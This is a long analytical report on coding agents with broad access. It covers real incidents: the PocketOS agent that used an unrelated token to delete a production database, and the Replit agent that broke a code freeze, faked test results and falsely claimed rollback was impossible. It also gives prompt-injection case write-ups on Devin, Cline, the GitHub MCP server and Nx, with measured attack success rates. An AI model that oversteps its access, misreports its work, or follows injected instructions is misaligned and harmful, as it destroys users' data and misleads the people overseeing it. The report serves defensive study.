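A classifier can prevent an agent from acquiring access as well as using it. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked it. But the classifier doesn't remove credentials the agent already has, so any harmful action it misses can do as much damage as those credentials allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment.

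### The case for broad access

Narrow permissions interrupt work, and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. Fixing login tests might require a newer package, a system library or a file from another repository. An agent is useful largely because it can work out such steps itself, and *Authorization Architectures* points out that this tempts developers to grant broad access at the start.

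In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under a strict policy modeled on common company rules. Under that policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could connect only to a fixed list of internet addresses. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

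Seven of the tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%. The agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. The researchers ran two tasks a hundred times each under the strict policy. In these runs, the agents usually built a workaround, such as compiling their tools from source, and the median cost roughly tripled.

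Most of the loss came from the 32 of 82 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strict policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). A team could therefore run its usual build and test commands under a policy first, and loosen the rules that break them.

The agents had to discover the restrictions from error messages, which may have made the restrictions more burdensome than necessary. Claude Code's sandbox names the blocked address in the command's result, so the model can at least request the right access. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether such messages help or measure how much security the restrictions provide.

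Their results support giving agents freedom to install software and change their working environment. They provide much less evidence about credentials, because the experiment restricted administrator rights, files and network connections on one machine but didn't remove logins to other systems. The agent could still complete the login fix if the cloud token were removed from the developer's laptop. An agent with full control of a disposable container can install whatever the tests need, and as long as it can't escape, a mistake can destroy only what the container holds and what its credentials can reach.

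## What have agents destroyed with broad access?

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was working on the company's test system when it found a powerful token, which it used to delete the database. Nine months earlier, an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database of business contacts. Both owners got their data back.

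People on both sides described the two deletions in enough detail to show how a missing plan, excess access and hidden reasoning combine. Two cases can't show how often agents destroy things, but Tang and colleagues' session logs suggest that such accidents are rare.

### From a staging task to the live database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the agent in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It kept its systems on Railway, which hosts applications and databases. The agent had a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system meant to be separate from production, the live system customers use.

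During the task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't describe it further, but the term usually means that a stored password or key differs from the one a service requires. A person would normally compare the two and correct whichever was wrong. The agent instead set out to delete a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

It needed a credential to do that, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. But the token also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this and that Railway gave no warning when they created the token.

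The agent then sent a single web request containing the token, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

The backups disappeared too. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

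Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and called volumeDelete on a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The agent's reason for treating the deletion as safe is less certain, because an explanation that a model generates on request is weak evidence of what led it to act. When Crane asked it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

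The agent also had a written rule never to guess. Another rule, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in git, the version-control program that most projects use, unless the user asked for them. The agent's request to the hosting company's API wasn't a git command, so the second rule didn't literally cover it, though the rule clearly applied in spirit. Neither rule was a technical limit, so neither could stop the request.

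### The date and the recovery

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, though accounts disagree. Crane wrote in his post of 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, a Friday, and that 23 April was the day before it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News report, describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April.

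They also differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mainly because the situation changed over the weekend. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS had restored an old backup that lacked every booking and new account from the past three months. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were no longer in the database.

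Late that weekend, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", so a small amount of data may still be missing, but neither company describes such a gap in these accounts. The claim that PocketOS permanently lost three months of bookings is therefore out of date.

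Railway could restore the data because it also keeps disaster backups at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane apparently didn't know the disaster backups existed, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether recovery was possible. Finding someone who could restore the data therefore took up most of the outage, and the restoration itself took very little of it.

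Cooper first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to Crane. He later told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Railway has since added the delay there. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib reports no reply from either.

### Which single change would have prevented it?

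A plan approved at the start of the task would probably not have helped. The agent turned to deletion only after it found the mismatch, so an honest initial plan wouldn't have included deleting anything. The agent would have had to stop when it found the mismatch and show a new plan. Crane would surely have asked about the token if that plan had included using one from an unrelated file. But he might have approved a plan that read only "delete and recreate the staging volume", because people often treat test data as disposable. That plan would have repeated the agent's false assumption, and only someone who checked the volume's identifier would have noticed.

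PocketOS could have prevented this request on its own by keeping the token off the computer. In a reply that PC Gamer quotes, Crane accepts that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer". But the company would have had to find every such key, and it didn't know that this one was dangerous.

A narrower token is an uncertain remedy, because Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered a suitable one. Crane complains that Railway doesn't let customers limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that PocketOS used the broadest kind of token, which covers a whole account. He says the right scope was available, since Railway also offers tokens for one workspace or one project and can restrict a project token to a single environment. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

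Railway therefore contradicts Crane about environments and projects, but not about operations, at least for tokens of the kind a developer stores in a file. If PocketOS had chosen a project token restricted to production so that it could manage its live service's domains, that token could apparently still have deleted the production volume. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have managed the live domains. Railway would have had to offer a token that could only change domains for it to be both useful and safe. Railway does describe a login system with more granular permissions, but it built that system for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

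Running the agent in the container from the previous section would also have made the request fail, even if the token's file had been in the project folder, because that container had no connection to Railway. But work on a staging system hosted by Railway may well require a connection to Railway, in which case PocketOS would have had to allow the connection that the agent used.

Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have stopped the deletion, since a message about deleting a production volume is rare enough to get attention. But automated scripts use the same API. Abdelwahab points out that they rely on it to carry out valid requests immediately, so requiring confirmation for every deletion would break some of them.

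Delayed deletion is the best of these changes for preventing lasting loss. Railway's dashboard already gave owners 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with the same delay in the API, he could have restored the volume himself that afternoon, regardless of which token the agent had found or what it had assumed. PocketOS would still have gone offline briefly. The delay also wouldn't help if an agent deleted or altered individual records in a database, because it only protects against the deletion of whole volumes.

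PocketOS should have removed the token and kept a recent backup with another company. Railway should have applied its existing delay to the API, which would have protected every customer who made PocketOS's mistake.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Replit is a platform where people create software by describing what they want to an agent. It supplied the agent and hosted both the application and the database, roles that Cursor and Railway had split at PocketOS.

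The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day and shows that the trouble began before the deletion. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a test. He then found that it had deleted his database.

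Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes a further rule in replit.md, a file the agent was supposed to follow. The rule prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. Lemkin had therefore asked in writing for a plan he could inspect.

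He didn't get one. According to screenshots that heise quotes, the agent later wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. In many projects, a script with that name updates a database's structure to match the code, and developers run it routinely on test databases. Here it would have run on live data, because Replit applications then used one database for both development and live use, according to The Register's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*.

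The agent's explanation doesn't establish what deleted the data, because a command that ran after the database was already empty can't have emptied it. The agent may have misread a query, or an earlier command may have deleted the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development and promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. His confirmation is better evidence of the deletion than anything the agent wrote, but it doesn't identify the command responsible.

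SaaStr counts 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses. The Register lists the 4,000 records of fictional people, often mentioned in retellings, as a separate error that Lemkin described in a video.

After the deletion, the agent made its most harmful false statement, telling Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. The agent had also contradicted Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as stating that a rollback includes database changes. Some accounts credit Lemkin with the recovery, while others, such as the Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credit Replit. Both are reasonable if Lemkin used a feature that Replit had built.

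On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze on a service like Replit, and that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this. He was right about enforcement, because the freeze was only an instruction, like "do not touch production", although Fortune (2025) calls it a protective measure intended to prevent changes to production.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the production one. This protects production data much better than a stricter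 rule in replit.md would, because an agent that ignores a freeze now reaches test data by default.

### How the failures combined

At PocketOS, the agent wrongly assumed that what it was about to delete belonged to staging. It showed no plan for the deletion, so nobody saw the assumption. The token it used allowed a request that might otherwise have been rejected, and a production database was lost. The agent stated its assumption only when Crane asked for an explanation, by which time it could only help in working out what had gone wrong.

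Of the three failures, excess access contributed most to the damage. With a token that could change only domains, an agent making the same false assumption would have received an error message. A plan would have provided a chance to intervene, though Crane might not have used it well. Hidden reasoning mattered least to the deletion itself, because nobody could have read an explanation and reacted within nine seconds.

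Hidden reasoning did more harm at Replit. The agent's false reports about tests and data misled Lemkin about the state of his application even before the deletion. Its false statement about rollback then gave him a reason to give up on recoverable data. If he had believed it for longer, he might have rebuilt the database from scratch and lost the data permanently. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion.

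Both agents acted directly on a running service, so neither deletion had to go through a pull request. Most of the GitHub controls Microsoft recommends would have had no effect. The two that apply are a least-privilege token and human approval before access to a protected environment.

### Other accidents

A planning mode should prevent such actions if the harness enforces it correctly. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands that deleted tracked files (files under version control) and stopped running programs. Plan Mode should have blocked these commands even though the agent ignored the instruction, but a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how it enforced its limits. Crane was collecting evidence against Cursor when he wrote this, but the admission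 he quotes came from the company.

Newer reports describe larger losses in less detail. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. If the report is accurate, the damage is worse than at PocketOS or Replit, because the show can't air. It would be unwise to draw conclusions about permissions or instructions from either report.

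The table compares the four cases with enough detail, including the scratch tables that Salomon and colleagues described.

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Replit, July 2025 | Cursor's Plan Mode, December 2025 | Scratch tables, undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging | Building a contacts application | Not given | Ordinary debugging |
| Credential or access | Account-wide Railway token from an unrelated file | The platform's connection to a database shared by development and live use | Commands on the user's machine | Production database credentials on developers' laptops |
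| Instruction in force | Never guess; no destructive git commands unless asked | Code freeze; no changes without permission | Run nothing | Not given |
| Plan shown before the damage | None for the deletion | None, although a written rule required one | Not given; Plan Mode failed to enforce its limits | Not given; the developers had switched off approval prompts |
| Damage | Production database and access to its backups; a weekend of disruption for customers | 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles | Tracked files deleted, programs stopped | Two temporary tables in production |
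| Recovery | Restored from Railway's backups over the weekend | Restored by rollback | Not given | None needed |
| Who attests it | Crane and Abdelwahab; both companies' chiefs | Lemkin and Masad, through The Register and Fortune | Crane, citing a Cursor employee | Salomon and colleagues, from confidential records |

As the scratch tables show, the amount of damage doesn't reflect how badly the agent behaved, so a team that judges its setup by past losses will tend to underestimate the risk.

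### Who was at fault?

Many people blame the user. According to a subheading in Fadilpašić's article about the 48,000 files, Reddit called the loss a classic case of someone getting what they asked for. The PocketOS case got a similar reaction on Railway's forum. When a customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its infrastructure, one person replied that people should be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

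Crane, quoted by PC Gamer, answers by comparing the vendors' safeguards to airbags. He asks whether a driver who paid for airbags is to blame for an accident if the car has none. The comparison is partly fair, because Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems, and Railway advertised backups. But a driver without airbags may still have caused the crash. PocketOS left a key where the agent could find it, and did not itself have a recent copy of the data its business depended on.

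Railway places more responsibility on the agent. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift. That describes the deletion well. A human contractor who found a key in an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume to fix a login problem would deserve most of the blame, and the agent's choice was also a serious error. Crane had paid for the most capable model available to him to reduce the risk of such errors.

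A tired employee or a faulty script with the same token could have sent the same request and taken the company offline. Railway considered deleting a volume dangerous enough to require a 48-hour delay in its dashboard, but its API had no such delay. Railway also admits that its setup process led people toward tokens with more access than they needed. PocketOS says it didn't know what the token could do. Because Railway knew about the hazard and could have removed it for everyone with one change, it bears the largest share of responsibility for the severity of the incident. PocketOS bears a smaller share for leaving the token within the agent's reach.

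Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Its agent searched for a credential outside the task and used it, and none of Cursor's advertised guardrails stopped the request. Crane doesn't say which guardrails were on, or whether the agent needed approval to run commands. If PocketOS had allowed all commands in advance, some of Cursor's responsibility would shift back to PocketOS.

The Replit case is easier to judge. Lemkin should have kept a copy of the data elsewhere and could have looked up how rollback worked. But Replit marketed itself as the safest place for this kind of work, sold it to people with no programming experience, and gave its agent the same database that the live application used. Lemkin had given clear instructions but had no way to enforce them. Masad didn't dispute that the platform should have made the deletion impossible.

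Applied to PocketOS, Microsoft's list of responsible people would include Crane's team but nobody at Railway or Cursor, even though Railway had designed the permissions the team chose from. A company investigating such an accident would do better to ask who, including its suppliers, could have made each safeguard work.

Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, where tokens are short-lived and the user selects which projects an agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that the server offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent that also has a terminal can bypass the server and send requests straight to the API if it finds an old token on the disk. The PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard's safeguards by sending a request straight to the API.

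## How do attackers exploit an agent's access?

The agent at PocketOS misused a token because it had guessed wrong. An attacker can cause the same kind of misuse deliberately by leaving instructions where an agent will read them. Suppose a developer asks an agent to go through new bug reports, and a stranger has written in one of them that the reply should include the project's settings file. A colleague would find the request odd, but the agent may treat it as part of the task and use the developer's credentials to open the file and post it.

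In a prompt injection attack, a stranger puts instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a bug report. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. The model receives the developer's request and the stranger's bug report as a single sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Warning the model to ignore instructions in bug reports doesn't reliably help, because the warning is part of the same sequence.

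Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users deliberately get a model to break its rules. The victim of prompt injection is usually the agent's own user.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can access private data, read text an attacker could have written, and send data out.

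Ordinary coding work often involves all three. The agent fixing login tests on a developer's laptop can read private code and saved passwords. When it searches the web for an error message or opens an unfamiliar package's documentation, it may read text written by a stranger. It can send data out in any web request or in a pull request to a public repository.

Removing any one of the three should prevent this kind of theft, but other attacks remain possible.

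| What the team removes | What this prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Theft of credentials and confidential code | Bad code in the project; hostile programs on the agent's machine |
| Untrusted content | Instructions from strangers | Instructions in a source the team wrongly trusts, such as a colleague's hijacked account |
| Ways to send data out | Theft, if the team closes every route | Deleted or altered data; a backdoor that somebody later merges |

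Each removal also limits what the agent can do. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read what strangers write, and an agent that works on a private project has to read private code. Credentials that the task doesn't need are usually the easiest part to remove.

Willison's condition covers only theft. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can delete a database is dangerous even without an internet connection, so a team also has to check what the agent can change.

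### Devin and the support tool

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access to Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes his test. He gave Devin a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool on a website he controlled. Devin followed the link, downloaded a program and tried to run it. When the operating system refused permission, Devin changed the file's permissions and ran the program.

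The program gave Rehberger remote control of Devin's machine and access to any secrets stored there. In early attempts, Devin stopped the program fairly quickly, but Rehberger found that this didn't protect the secrets, because a program can send them out within milliseconds.

Rehberger demonstrated the attack only on his own Devin session. He reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged it a few days later but hadn't answered his questions about a fix after more than 120 days, so he published. In a second post on Embrace The Red, *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, he recommends that Cognition block internet access by default and let customers open specific connections.

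It is unclear how much Cognition has changed since. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that Devin's documented default settings don't filter incoming text or require approval for actions. Adversa AI's rating is based on documented defaults, so it doesn't show whether Rehberger's attack would still work.

Rehberger reported weaknesses similar to Devin's in other tools that August, including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

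### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a CI workflow in which Claude read and sorted every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. The triage job's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push code. But the job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the triage job could plant code in the cache, and the release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline, would then run it.

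The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times before publishing *Clinejection* on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages.

On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another agent. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the token. Rizwan stresses that Cline's own program was unchanged and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. But whoever held the token could have published malware just as easily.

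The unauthorized release was a real attack, but nobody has proved how the attacker got the token. Khan had tested the injection only on a copy of the repository. He found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the triage job the most obvious route but doesn't claim to be certain. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it, then used an injection against the triage agent to steal the credentials.

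Cline has removed the triage agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

### A public issue and private repositories

A connected tool server can be enough for an attack, without the shell that the attacker needed in *Clinejection*. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows this with GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent read and change repositories through the user's account. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a malicious issue. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

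The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The server worked as designed, because the user's account had access to those repositories. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow".

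Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix this with changes to the server alone, but GitHub has since made the attack harder. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets. This can catch an access token, but probably not private information such as a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes invisible characters and hidden markup before the model receives the text. The filter is on by default, but it doesn't remove visible instructions.

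The December release also added an optional lockdown mode, which limits what the agent sees in public repositories to items from people with permission to push code. GitHub presents it as protection for automated workflows such as issue triage. Lockdown mode would have hidden the malicious issue if a stranger had written it. It would also hide honest bug reports from strangers, which triage agents are often set up to handle.

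Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. The agent could still read the malicious issue and obey it, but it couldn't reach the private repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces this rule, but an access token limited to one repository would have much the same effect.

### Malware that called the developer's agent

The attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, did far more damage than the other three cases. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they stayed for four hours.

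The attackers got in through one of Nx's workflows, not through an agent. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) explains that the workflow ran text from a pull request's title as shell commands. The workflow's token could also write to the repository, because Nx still used an old GitHub default. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers used this access to steal Nx's npm token.

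Installing an infected package ran a script that collected credentials from the victim's machine. The script then looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and used them, with their permission checks switched off, to search for more sensitive files. It posted what it found to a public repository on the victim's GitHub account.

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the s1ngularity attack exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users. In a second phase, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the first repositories.

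The agents contributed surprisingly little. Wiz found that they produced data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it examined contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. Only about half the victims had any of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its runs.

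The malware gave the agents their task directly, so strictly speaking this wasn't prompt injection. The malware didn't need an agent to steal credentials that any program on the laptop could read. Nx now requires a person to approve each release and no longer uses stored npm tokens for publishing.

### How common are real attacks?

Public attacks on other people's agents seem to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from readers but that agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, more than half of which targeted the agents that maintainers use for triage, review or CI.

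In one attack, from July 2026, maintainers of Gemini CLI saw what looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. It also contained hidden instructions intended to make the project's own agent for finding duplicate reports expose the workflow's GitHub token. One in five attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had apparently studied the project's setup first.

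The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only hidden text. For example, an attacker could have exploited Cline's triage agent through an issue's title, which everyone can see.

In two thirds of the 2,281 cases of hidden text for agents, projects were using hidden comments to pass notes between their own agents, with no attack involved. This is still risky, because anyone who can comment can forge such a note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that recorded approvals or bypassed checks. An agent that trusts such notes could accept a forged one as permission.

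### How often does injection succeed?

Researchers have also measured how often injection works once an agent reads the text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it.

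*Beyond the Payload* (2026) put injections in a repository's configuration or test files and varied how the user worded an ordinary request. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) ran a standard set of injections against Codex and Claude Code. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from GitHub offline against five models.

| Test | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Human attackers who could see the conversation and try repeatedly; all three types of agent | From 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
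| *Beyond the Payload* | Poisoned configuration file; baseline request to prepare the project's environment | Codex: 31.0% with GPT-5.4, 25.0% with GPT-5.5; OpenCode with GPT-5.4: 17.1%; Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6: 5.6% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Standard injections | Codex with GPT-5.4: 23.3%; Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5: 16.7% |
| Nakibly and Babo | Real attacks from GitHub, replayed offline | 19% for one small, fast model |

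These rates aren't comparable across tests, because the competition counts every failed idea as an attempt, whereas a benchmark usually consists of attacks that somebody has already chosen. Dziemian and colleagues also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, such as the exact action to aim for, so they describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

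Comparisons within a test are more useful. The attack in *Beyond the Payload* worked almost twice as often in Codex as in OpenCode when both ran GPT-5.4, so the harness matters here too. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code resisted slightly more attacks than Codex but completed far fewer assigned tasks (36.7% against 70.0%), so it may appear safer partly because it did less.

### Will better models solve the problem?

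There is some evidence that using stronger models and filtering hidden text will help. Attacks succeeded about one seventeenth as often against the best model in the competition as against the worst. Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks on five models and report success only against the small, fast one. Even that model stopped complying once they removed the hidden comments. A team that uses a strong model and filters hidden text will probably defeat most of the attacks now on GitHub.

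But more capable models aren't reliably more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents in general, found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is encouraging, but Nano's low rate may partly reflect that it is worse at carrying out any instructions, including an attacker's.

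Low success rates also give limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average for one success, and opening an issue on GitHub is free. Real attackers get less feedback than the competitors did, and a maintainer might notice 200 strange issues. Still, Willison is right that stopping 95% of attacks is inadequate for security, because attackers can keep rewording their text until one gets through.

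A model could ignore every malicious instruction and still cause harm. In August 2026, Willison (2026) described an exploit by Rehberger, then added a reader's correction that the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. The attack worked through the agent's environment. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions wouldn't necessarily prevent such an attack.

### When resistance fails

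Limits on an agent's access apply whether or not the model recognizes an attack. If Devin's machine had held no secrets and had been unable to connect to unknown addresses, Rehberger's issue could still have misled the agent, but he could not have stolen secrets or controlled the machine remotely. Willison and Rehberger both recommend isolating unattended agents this way.

Cline's case shows that such limits help but can fail. The triage job had no permission to push code, and the company found no unauthorized changes in its source repository. But although the maintainers had limited the job's token, they had not separated the job from everything else that could lead to the publishing credentials. Rizwan now compares giving an agent a shell in CI, where it reads strangers' text, to giving every GitHub user a shell. A team can check its own setup by asking what a hostile stranger could do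 with the agent's tools, files and connections.

For the login fix, the container with a one-repository token would pass most of this test. But an attacker who took control of the agent might still get private code out, because the container has to connect to GitHub, where the attacker can have an account too. The attacker could also have the agent add a backdoor to the login code and describe it as a bug fix. The token would allow this because the agent's job is to write login code. The team would have to catch the backdoor when it reviews the change.

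## What does a review of the diff alone miss?

A reviewer can sometimes catch a backdoor by reading the diff, because the diff contains the harmful code. Other problems come from what the agent assumed, ran or left out, which the diff doesn't record.

Microsoft's module gives the example of an agent that fixes a security vulnerability, passes CI and later causes a regression, meaning that something that used to work breaks. It doesn't describe the vulnerability, so suppose it is in the online shop from the migration example, where anyone can read a stranger's invoice by changing the number at the end of an invoice's web address. An agent adds three lines that show an invoice only to a visitor logged in to the account that placed the order. It also adds a test that checks that one customer gets an error when trying to open another's invoice. CI passes, a reviewer approves the change and somebody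 merges it. Two weeks later, a customer who ordered as a guest, without an account, complains that the invoice link in her email no longer works.

### What the diff leaves out

The diff of this fix contains three new lines and a test. The table lists what else might have happened during the work.

| Missing from the diff | In the invoice fix | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| The request as the agent understood it | The issue asked it to stop strangers reading invoices; it took this to mean that only account holders may read them | The plan, if there is one |
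| Rejected alternatives | A long random code in each link would have worked for guests too, but the agent didn't want to change the emails | The session log, if the agent wrote the idea down |
| Commands run | It deleted and rebuilt the local test database to get the tests to start | The session log |
| Changes outside the repository | It switched off page caching on the staging server and left it off | The session log; the server's own log |
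| Tests skipped | The guest checkout tests need a payment key that neither the agent nor CI had | The CI log |
| Unchecked assumptions | Every order belongs to an account | Possibly nowhere |

A reviewer who knows the shop could work out the last item from the code, since the new lines require an account, but only if she thought of guests herself. She couldn't learn about the change to the staging server from the diff.

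Even a log of the agent's actions may not explain them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an entry such as "selected tool A" records the outcome but omits the alternatives and the evidence available at the time. It recommends recording the inputs, the intended action, the tool's response and the resulting state for each step. A link to the "current" state of the repository is not enough, because the repository will have changed by the time of the review. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a similar gap in finished code, which doesn't show what test failure prompted each change.

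### A deployment that nobody checked

Reviewers often rely on the agent's own report to learn what the diff leaves out. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a report can go wrong. The team uses coding agents to build MewDesign, a commercial design product. Their paper is unrelated to the Anthropic page of the same name.

Suppose an agent asks a service to deploy a new version of a program. The service replies with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful request, and the agent reports that the new version is deployed and healthy. But the reply means only that the service accepted the request. The service may still have to build the new version, start it and direct users to it, and any of these steps can fail while the old version keeps running.

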